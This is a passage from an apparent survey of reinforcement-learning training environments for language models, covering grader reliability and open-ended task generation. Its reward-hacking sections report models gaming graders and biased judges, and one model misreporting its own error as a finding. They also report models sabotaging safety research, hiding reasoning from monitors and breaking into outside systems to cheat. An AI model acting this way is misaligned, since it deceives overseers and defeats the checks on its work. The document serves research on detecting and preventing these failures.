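A common reply is that those runs were too short and their problems too familiar. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes researchers who hold that a model can find new solutions if it trains long enough on new kinds of task. ProRL, the very long training run described earlier, is the best-known attempt to show this. The survey describes the current consensus as a compromise in which reinforcement learning sharpens a model's choices where it already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of what it can do. The contrast that Cheng, Huang and colleagues found between mathematics and BoxNet fits that view.

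*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence both that training makes a model's existing solutions more likely and that it can improve reasoning. The researchers found 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always choosing its most likely next token, got wrong before training but solved after it. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, so training had made existing solutions more likely. Short training mainly improved the format of the answers. But when the researchers continued for 2,000 more steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even under marking that was lenient about format. They describe this as a modest real gain in reasoning.

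The evidence most relevant to environments comes from *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the question is different when models use tools. To find the nationality of a film's director, a model has to look up the film and then search for the director. If it can search only once per attempt, extra attempts don't help. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions with a search tool, then counted how many test questions it solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

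| Type of question (100 of each) | Solved before training | Solved after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Mathematics, no tool and no training | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |

Zhai and colleagues call the first row a substantial expansion of ability, but the numbers are too small to support that. If a gain and a loss were equally likely, six changes would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. The mathematics row shows how much these lists change even without training on the subject. They change because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts more often than not. Pooling the two kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, which is better evidence of a small expansion. The trained model was also no more reliable than the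 original on a single attempt, which is odd because the training rewarded single attempts.

The evidence comparing reinforcement learning with imitation is firmer. Zhai and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on expert solutions to the same 200 questions. On questions with dependent searches, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the imitating model never solved, while the imitating model solved only one that the other never did. Even so, their explanation of the gain is closer to the sceptics' account. Training shifted the model towards strategies it already had, and most of the improvement was in how it used the information it found.

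The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable and sometimes slightly extends the limit of what it can do. But the line between existing and new abilities depends on how rarely a model can succeed and still count as having an ability. A model usually gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it could solve nearly anything.

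Reliability matters a great deal for agents. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, and any error ruins it. If training raises a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 98%, the share of jobs it finishes rises from 12% to 67%. Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, is almost 100% in both cases, so it shows almost no improvement. But an employer can't issue the same refund 64 times and keep the best result. Making many attempts helps mainly when failures are harmless and a program can identify the success, as in a mathematical proof.

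Corecraft reports that, after training, the model solved 19 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10, and solved 38 at least once, up from 32. Three runs are far too few to show that the model couldn't have solved the extra six tasks before training, but nearly doubling the number it solves consistently would matter to anyone using it.

### Real work

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks that its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, which used six models and, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), 11 tasks. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Graders applied the criteria that Epoch AI uses for its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

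Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. If a person had submitted any of the models' work, it would have been rejected or sent back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about those models. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time.

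*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November, none of six newer models met the employee standard either, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects. These tests can't show how much environments contributed to any model's performance, because they compare finished models that also differ in pretraining and in many other ways.

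A model can improve a lot on a task and still miss a standard that requires it to meet every criterion, so the failures don't rule out the transfer of skills from environments, either. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that requires judgment. This could be because models learn most where a grader can check the result, or because judgment is harder to learn by any method.

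Scores have also risen quickly on the Remote Labor Index, another test of real work. It gives agents freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, nearly double the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so training doesn't account for all of the increase from 2.5%, and it is unknown how much came from environments.

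## Can graders be trusted, and what happens when they are wrong?

People judged the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but a training run needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers leave most grading to software. A grader can make a mistake by accepting work that doesn't do what the task required or by rejecting work that does.

### Five kinds of grader

| Grader | What it may wrongly accept | What it may wrongly reject |
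|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | A guess, a copied answer or a right answer reached by faulty reasoning | A right answer in another form, such as $288 for $287.62 |
| Unit tests | Code that works only on the tested inputs, or that works but is badly designed | A correct program that breaks an unstated assumption in the tests |
| Database state | The required change along with a harmful one that nobody checked for | A valid outcome that differs from the reference |
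| Written rubric, applied by a model | An answer that touches on a criterion without meeting it, or a poor answer that meets them all | A good point in unexpected words, or a merit that no criterion covers |
| Learned preference score | A long or flattering answer | A short or blunt answer that is correct |

Graders that check for exact answers or run unit tests apply the same rule every time, but they check only the result. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer can't distinguish reasoning that produced the answer from reasoning that merely looks convincing. Tests also miss much of what makes code good. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a project's tests, but some make better design decisions than others.

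A learned preference score comes from a model that predicts which answers people would prefer. People tend to prefer long answers and answers that agree with them, so the scoring model picks up both biases. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, describes a regular pattern in which heavy training against such a score keeps raising it after the true quality of the answers has begun to fall. The survey also reports a much odder bias in a scoring model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT then kept mentioning them.

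### Comparing a database before and after an attempt

The *Echoverse* applications described earlier show how a grader can check what an agent did instead of what it reports. Suppose the task is to book a particular flat for two guests. Grading works like this:

1. When the pipeline creates the task, it queries the application's database to work out the change that a correct booking should make. This is the reference.
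2. Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the database.
3. When the agent stops, a program lists every difference between the original copy and the final one.
4. A judging model compares that list with the reference and returns 1 or 0.

The judge uses the difference, not just the final state, so an agent can't pass because the right booking was already there. If the task is to look something up, the judge compares the agent's answer with a value from the database. If the task requires both an answer and a change, the final score is the lower of the two scores.

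Pandya and colleagues use a model for the last step because an exact match would wrongly reject a rounded price, or a correct booking with a different value in an unimportant field. The judge is given only the goal, the outcome and the reference, not the screenshots, the agent's actions or the agent's own account of them. Judges on live websites have to use that kind of evidence to decide whether an attempt of perhaps fifty steps succeeded, and their typical mistake is to accept an agent's confident report of something it didn't do. Comparing two short records is much easier, and it takes little enough compute to do after every attempt.

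This design has gaps, though. The judge is instructed to tolerate extra changes, so that an agent doesn't fail for also starring an email it was asked to mark as read. An agent that booked the right flat but also cancelled another guest's stay would presumably pass. The instructions also set a score of 1 for making all the required changes and 0 for making none or completely wrong ones, but they don't specify a score for making half of the required changes.

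The reference can also be wrong. In the team-messaging application, it no longer matched the data, and correcting it raised the share of gradable tasks from 34% to 99%.

It is also hard to tell from a database whether an agent is on the right track halfway through a task. For reinforcement learning, Pandya and colleagues therefore added a second judge, which scores each step from screenshots. This reintroduces some of the risk they had avoided. To limit it, they cancel the last step's reward whenever the outcome is wrong and leave the step scores out of their test results.

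### Why training magnifies a grader's mistakes

Reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the intended work, can be fairly mild. For example, a coding agent may find the maintainers' fix in a repository's later history and copy it. This removes the fault and passes the tests, but the agent hasn't practised finding faults. Such copying can be common. According to Rogero, Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, and the model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution.

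In a benchmark, a grader's mistake distorts a measurement but leaves the model as it was. In training, it changes what the model does next. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt 99% of the time and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, while the other 1% of the time it takes a shortcut that always passes. A benchmark would report 10.9%, which overstates the model's ability by about one percentage point. Now suppose that each round of training changes how often the model uses each approach in proportion to its average score. If $s$ is the share of attempts that use the shortcut, the share in the next round is

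$$s' = \frac{s}{s + 0.1(1-s)}$$

The shortcut's share of attempts rises from 1% to 9%, then 50%, then 91%. Real training moves in much smaller steps, and honest attempts improve along the way, but the shortcut still becomes more common. Harder tasks favor the shortcut more. Under GRPO, if only one attempt in a group of eight passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the pass is real or false.

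Consistent mistakes do more damage than random ones. If a grader rejects one correct answer in twenty at random, the errors mostly average out and only slow training. If it always rejects answers that use a particular correct method, the model learns to avoid that method.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to test whether a model would exploit them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction following and medical questions, and added a bonus whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs. In four of those six, it ended up worse at the task than before training. With a bonus for self-praise, for example, its score on the medical benchmark HealthBench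 fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

The model learned to exploit a bias sooner when the feature the grader favored already tended to appear in good answers. In the instruction-following runs, it began exploiting the preference for certain words after 116 steps, but the preference for self-praise only after 478. A short trial run can therefore miss a flaw that ruins a longer run.

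### Can rubrics grade work with no single right answer?

Medical advice and research summaries have no answer key, so developers grade them with rubrics like the expert criteria for Corecraft's simulated support desk. Developers often give some criteria more weight than others.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how often several grading models apply such criteria wrongly, taking the majority vote of three stronger models as correct. The table shows mistakes as a share of all criteria graded.

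| Grading model | Medicine: wrongly accepted | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly accepted | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These rates come from answers by a model that hadn't yet trained against any of the graders. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. A grader's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how much of the later improvement will be real.

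The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to give credit for a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of its parts. Graders also gave credit when an answer only implied a claim or was only on the right general topic. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

A better grader doesn't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. After a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

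The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to penalties for errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once and used models rather than doctors to judge overall quality. But model judges often favour longer answers, so bias probably doesn't explain why they rated the untrained model's shorter answers higher.

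Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar gap between score and quality. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and had two judges grade its answers to a separate medical benchmark. The score from the judge used in training rose to 72%, but the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

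Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion counts toward the score every time. They score all attempts at a task on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the scores comparable. This reduced the damage but did not prevent it. On science questions, the 8B model finished near 53% instead of 46%, after a peak of almost 70%.

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a single right answer, at least for a while. HealthBench scores rose in Wang and colleagues' run without a planted bias, and they kept rising to the end of training when Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger grader. But a developer needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop training, because the training score may never show a problem.

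### What audits involve and what they cost

Using a stronger judge is the most direct check on grading, but Yang and colleagues say it costs about 20 times as much as the judge they trained with. Suppose one grading call reads 3,000 tokens and writes 1,000. At the prices they list, a million calls would cost about $1,050 with the cheap judge and $24,000 with the strong one. Having the strong judge grade only 1,000 answers every 20 steps of a 600-step run would cost about $720. For short answers, such audits are cheap compared with using the strong judge throughout, but long agent attempts would cost more to audit because there is more to read.

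Some checks don't need an outside judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. When the gap stopped shrinking, the score from the stronger judges had usually stopped improving too.

Developers can also monitor the model's written reasoning. In one benchmark that Rogero reviews, the reasoning contained an explicit rationale for the exploit in 72% of reward hacking episodes. But if developers penalize a model in training for what the monitor finds, the model may learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating.

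With agents, much of the expense is people's time. Barber and Denain report that their interviewees cited robustness against reward hacking more consistently than any other quality, even though models had become better behaved over the previous year. Blocking one route may not be enough, because agents can look for others, as they did when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain ways of reaching GitHub. Testing by hand can also miss faults that affect only agents, such as the one in the lodging application's guest control. Pandya and colleagues therefore have other agents examine failed attempts and repair the application, task or grader, but they don't allow repairs that reduce the task's requirements.

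### What learning to exploit graders does to a model

A model that learns some exploits may become more likely to use others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on one set of exploits and testing them on different ones. After fine-tuning, GPT-OSS models exploited the unfamiliar graders more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

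Training can also make a model pay more attention to the grader. OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning for capabilities went on, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task would be scored or overseen. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this makes a model's behaviour harder to interpret, since the model may act differently when it suspects a test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave o3 conflicting beliefs about what users wanted and what graders would reward. Rogero reports that o3 increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed.

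The most worrying result comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Researchers trained models in coding environments with known weaknesses. The models that learned to exploit these weaknesses also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research, none of which the training had rewarded. When narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour like this, it is called emergent misalignment. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from ordinary chats but not from more complex tasks.

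The most reliable remedy in that study was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating doesn't lead to other misbehaviour. One possible explanation is that training no longer teaches the model that it is a rule-breaker.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the problem and the remedy with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave the model hints about the weaknesses. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned and, for example, framed a colleague in a simulated office. Models trained with an inoculation prompt, or on a version with the weaknesses fixed, did not become more misaligned.

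They also tried to inoculate the model with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Its answers seemed to reflect this view, even in debates. After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Changing a model's stated beliefs is therefore not a reliable substitute for fixing the grader.

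Learning to cheat doesn't always lead a model to misbehave in other ways. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B learned, without hints, to cheat often in a varied set of coding environments, yet showed almost no wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny also note that another replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Whether cheating spreads to other misbehaviour may depend on the model, the variety of exploits and whether the model was told about them beforehand, but no experiment has yet separated these factors.

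The remedies may also work less well than they seem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide the misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it, so a model that passes ordinary safety tests may still be misaligned.

Developers can avoid relying on such remedies by fixing the environment, but only if they find the weakness in time. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system at the company for more than two months in 2026 before a crash revealed it. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to use the same system, and soon afterwards they broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests.

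## What did research on open-ended learning show about generating tasks automatically?

Long before developers trained language models on generated tasks, researchers used computers to generate tasks for simulated robots and game players. In much of this work, known as open-endedness research, they studied whether a system can keep producing challenges that are both new and learnable. The usual inspiration is natural evolution, which produced both a problem, reaching the leaves of tall trees, and a solution, the giraffe, and is still producing new problems and solutions after more than a billion years.

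### Evolving obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, applied this idea to simulated two-legged robots crossing obstacle courses. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling, and a score of 230 counts as solving a course. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

1. It creates new courses by randomly changing existing ones, for example by widening a gap. It only changes courses on which the walker already scores at least 200.
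2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries each walker on the other courses, and copies it to any course where it does better than the current walker.

POET keeps a new course only if its walker starts with a score between 50 and 300, which removes courses that are too hard or too easy. It gives priority to the courses that differ most from earlier ones.

Copying walkers between courses was essential. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to move in a crouch. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it often stumbled and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the standing walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. A walker that kept the crouch reached 309.

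Without this copying, POET solved none of the hardest courses, which combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers towards courses that POET had solved by gradually raising the difficulty, but with the same amount of training, these walkers failed on the harder courses. So knowing the final goal was not enough to identify the tasks that would lead to it.

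### Why regret rules out impossible levels

POET's limits of 50 and 300 are specific to this robot's scoring system. A more general method needs another way to tell a hard task from an impossible one, since a learner fails at both. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed PAIRED, which trains three neural networks together. An adversary designs mazes by placing the start, the goal and the walls. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train, and the antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same mazes.

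The adversary's reward is the protagonist's regret, which normally means the difference between the best possible result and the result the agent achieved. Nobody knows the best possible result in a newly invented maze, so PAIRED uses the antagonist's result instead:

$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P, \pi^A) = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

Here $\theta$ is the design of the maze, $\pi^P$ and $\pi^A$ are the policies (rules for choosing actions) of the protagonist and antagonist, and $U^{\theta}$ is the reward a policy earns in that maze. The antagonist learns to increase the regret, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

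Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point and failing earns 0. The table shows average rewards in four imaginary mazes.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A few walls to get around | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Solvable, but too hard for both agents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An older approach, minimax training, rewards the adversary whenever the protagonist does badly. The adversary can then get the highest reward by walling off the goal, which teaches the protagonist nothing. Under PAIRED, the adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze because the antagonist fails too.

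Maximising regret also leads the adversary to choose mazes just beyond the protagonist's ability. If faster solutions get more reward, regret is highest on the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the adversary has to find a harder one.

A weakness of PAIRED is that it also gives no reward for a solvable maze that is too hard for both agents, such as the third maze in the table. The protagonist's worst-case regret is theoretically guaranteed to be as low as possible if training reaches an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own policy. But Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents together may never reach that point.

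Agents trained with PAIRED solved a human-designed test maze called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another called Maze in 18%. Agents from minimax training solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on randomly placed walls solved neither.

### Editing levels, and a simpler score

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the adversary with random editing, because learning to design a whole maze is difficult. The method, ACCEL, starts with simple levels such as an empty room. It makes small changes to levels where the agent's estimated regret is high, and keeps the edited versions that also have high regret. This works if a small change to a high-regret level often produces another high-regret level.

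ACCEL's agents succeeded in 53% of attempts at mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, much larger than any they had trained on, compared with 25% for the next best method. On the type of obstacle course used in POET, ACCEL produced levels of comparable difficulty with less than 0.5% as much simulated experience, although POET trains a specialist for each course and ACCEL trains one generalist.

These results don't show that regret was the reason for the success, because ACCEL has to estimate it. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two common estimates in a robot navigation simulator. The estimates were a poor guide to which levels the agent could still learn from, and often selected levels it had already mastered. Regret itself worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it exactly.

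They proposed a simpler score called learnability. If $p$ is the agent's success rate on a level, its learnability is

$$p(1-p)$$

One justification for the score is that it multiplies $p$, the chance of a success to learn from, by $1-p$, the room left for improvement. The score is also the square of $\sigma$, the multiplier in GRPO's update on a pass-or-fail task, so both peak at a success rate of 50% and are zero at 0% and 100%. Research on mazes and robots therefore led to nearly the same rule that developers of language models use to select tasks by pass rate.

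By default, Rutherford and colleagues' method tests the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. It beat ACCEL and several other methods in four domains. But random levels cost almost nothing to try in a fast simulator. At Greenblatt's estimate of $0.10 to $1 per attempt, trying each of 5,000 hard software tasks once would cost between $500 and $5,000, and one attempt isn't enough to estimate a pass rate.

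### Learning from a vast set of games

POET and PAIRED varied the layout of a level but kept the goal the same. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) varied the goal too. DeepMind's XLand system, introduced in the paper, generates three-dimensional worlds containing ramps, movable objects and other players. It builds goals from about 200 simple conditions, such as holding a yellow sphere or seeing an opponent. These conditions combine into more than $10^{37}$ possible two-player games.

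Most of these games are too easy or too hard for any particular agent. XLand therefore uses a proposed task only if it passes three tests, each based on ten attempts:

- The agent rarely gets a high score.
- The agent usually does better than a player that acts at random.
- The random player does badly.

The second test removes impossible tasks, because an agent can't beat random actions if no action earns any reward. XLand trains a population of agents, and the thresholds in these tests change as better agents replace weaker ones.

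After five generations of training, the final agent earned some reward on every held-out test task that a person could solve. This was a low bar, since satisfying the goal for a single moment of a two-minute game was enough. With about 30 minutes of further training, the agent could also greatly improve its score on an unfamiliar task, while an agent starting from scratch often failed completely.

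Choosing tasks to suit the agent made a large difference. When the researchers removed this step from a similar training run, the score that the agent exceeded on 90% of the test tasks fell by about 65%.

A task can be learnable and pass XLand's tests but still be pointless. An agent that has learned to collect two sticks might make progress at collecting three, then four, without learning anything useful. OMNI (2023) finds tasks on which the agent is improving, then uses a language model to choose those that people would probably find interesting, given what the agent can already do. Agents trained this way did better in several simulated worlds, including a simplified version of Minecraft, than agents trained on random tasks or on tasks selected by progress alone.

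### Language models that set their own problems

A language model can also write the tasks, so they don't have to be built from a fixed set of walls, stumps or spheres. Usually, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them, and the proposer receives the highest reward for problems that the solver sometimes gets right. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, that work this way without human-written tasks. A later system, Agent0, extends the method to agents that use tools.

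In Absolute Zero, the proposer writes short Python programs, and the solver may have to predict what one will print. Running the program gives the correct answer. The resulting model did better on programming and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of examples that people had selected. R-Zero also works when there is no program to run, because it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. It raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics benchmarks by about 6.5 points.

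*R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds and drifts back towards the original model's performance. Most such systems discourage the proposer from writing similar-looking questions in the same batch, but the proposer can still repeat questions from earlier rounds or write different-looking questions that require the same skill. The *R-Diverse* method encourages variety across rounds and skills. Its solver kept improving for five rounds, which is too few to establish that the improvement would continue.

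In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), the proposer's problems also stopped changing much early in training, at about the time the solver usually stops improving. The researchers suggest that self-play works in games such as Go because the rules determine which moves are legal and who wins, but nothing comparable checks a question written in ordinary language.

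A solver's attempts can also become so similar that the proposer has little to learn from. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a solver whose attempts at any given problem became nearly identical under one training method. It then solved most problems either every time or never, so the proposer could find few at the right difficulty. The solver solved about the same share of problems as it did without a proposer. With another training method, the solver's attempts stayed varied, and the proposer's problems seemed to help keep them varied.

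Bad training data can cause a more serious failure. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven combinations of rewards and filtering on two tasks, predicting the output of Python programs and of expressions in a tiny invented language. Training collapsed irreversibly under every reward design when there was no filter on which problems entered the training set. Quirks of Python can't explain the collapse, because it also happened with the invented language, which has simple, fully predictable rules.

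The collapse was faster when only the proposer had access to correct answers and the solver's reward still came from its own output. A plausible explanation is that the proposer learned to pose problems the solver got wrong, while the solver was rewarded for giving consistent answers and became more confident in its mistakes. Correct answers seem to help only if the solver's reward also depends on them.

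These loops are even harder to run on open-ended work. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that a proposer can't use a success rate to judge how hard an essay or analysis task is if nobody can say what counts as success. It may swing between trivial tasks and ones too hard to teach anything. Proposers also tend to choose tidy, familiar tasks over unusual ones such as interpreting a subtle metaphor.

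### From correct simulators to generated software

The early systems are good evidence that a program can find useful tasks in a space people have defined, but weaker evidence that it can create new environments in Zhang and colleagues' sense. POET, PAIRED, ACCEL and XLand mostly generated new tasks rather than new environments, since the controls and physics stayed the same. The closest equivalent for language models is RLVE, in which people write each environment and a program varies the problems.

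The early systems also had reliable simulators. A maze program can detect whether the agent has reached the goal, and every maze it generates runs. XLand generated some impossible test tasks, mostly because their goals depended on moving or controlling another player. The researchers traced only one of these tasks to a fault in the simulated physics, which had put an object out of reach. Impossible tasks would do little harm in training, because the agent gets no reward for them and the filter rejects them.

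Generated software is much less reliable. Checks for faults and solvability removed about three quarters of the tasks in the pool of 14,399 command-line environments described earlier. Li and colleagues say that methods for checking an environment's correctness are well established, which seems optimistic given how many faults the pipelines have to remove and how often models find weaknesses in graders. They also say that methods for judging an environment's diversity, complexity and resemblance to the real world need much more research. That is convincing, because a simulated office, unlike a maze, has to resemble real offices enough for the training to be useful.

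Faulty graders are a particular problem for methods that choose tasks by regret or learnability. If a test fails at random half the time, however good the solution is, the task has a pass rate of 50% and gets the highest possible learnability score. Yet there is nothing to learn from its passes and failures. In practice, PAIRED compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average, so this task would also have a regret of about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as for the best maze in the table above.

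An exploitable grader can be worse, because if the antagonist finds the exploit first, regret is high and the adversary is rewarded for producing more exploitable tasks. Regret rules out impossible tasks only when the scores are correct. A generator of software tasks therefore needs a separate check on correctness, like the one in the reward for DeepSeek-AI's task-writing model.

### Has any system kept producing useful novelty?

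No system has yet kept producing useful novelty without limit, and a finite experiment could never prove that one would. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test in *Enhanced POET*, counting the new courses that POET created and later solved. A course counted only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers produced so far. The original POET stopped adding to this count after about 20,000 rounds. Its courses could contain only a few types of obstacle, each with a maximum size, so it gradually ran out of new courses to create.

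The researchers then used small neural networks to generate the ground, which allowed almost any shape of terrain. They also changed how POET measures novelty. A course now counts as different if it changes the ranking of the walkers. For instance, a high-stepping walker that comes last on flat ground might come first among stumps. This measure needs no information about stumps or gaps, so other researchers could use it in different environments.

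With these changes, the count was still rising after 60,000 rounds, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Growth slowed a little after 30,000 rounds, which Wang and colleagues attribute to harder courses needing more training. They expect growth to stop eventually because of the obstacle courses rather than the algorithm, since a two-legged robot can cross only so many kinds of terrain.

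Software offers far more room for new tasks than obstacle courses do, but a larger space of tasks doesn't fix what stalled the language models that set their own problems. Those models stalled after a few rounds, long before they could have run out of problems, because the proposer kept producing similar ones, the solver's attempts became too uniform, or the training data became unreliable.

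## Can data from deployed products replace built environments?

Users of a released product bring it new work every day, and developers can record that work. These records, called deployment interaction data, include users' requests, the model's actions, the results and any feedback. A developer that could train on them directly might not need to build as many environments.

### The case for learning from real use

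Usage records show what people want from a model. A neolab researcher told Barber and Denain that people who write tasks need to know how others use AI tools. A company that runs a popular tool can look this up in its records.

The records also stay current. When programmers switch to a new library, their requests change too. A copied application has to be updated by hand. Each record also costs the developer far less than a task bought from a supplier, because the user provides the problem and often pays for the session.

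Deployed products can generate an enormous volume of data. Cursor's Tab feature, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The best-known argument for learning from experience comes from the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. In 2025 they divided recent AI into three eras, which TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* summarizes. The Go-playing program AlphaGo belongs to the era of simulation, and GPT-3 began the era of human data. In the third, the era of experience, agents learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Silver and Sutton expect these agents to keep learning over a long life instead of in short,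 separate conversations. Rewards would come from what happens in the world instead of a person's advance judgment of an action.

This argument supports learning from experience in general, which doesn't have to come from customers. Silver and Sutton's first example of the new era is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached a medal-winning standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by practising with software that checks formal proofs. That software is a built environment with an unusually reliable grader.

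Their preference for rewards based on consequences counts against some product feedback. A user who clicks thumbs-up on an investment plan approves of it before anyone knows how it will turn out. Whether a programmer keeps the model's code for a month is closer to the kind of reward they prefer.

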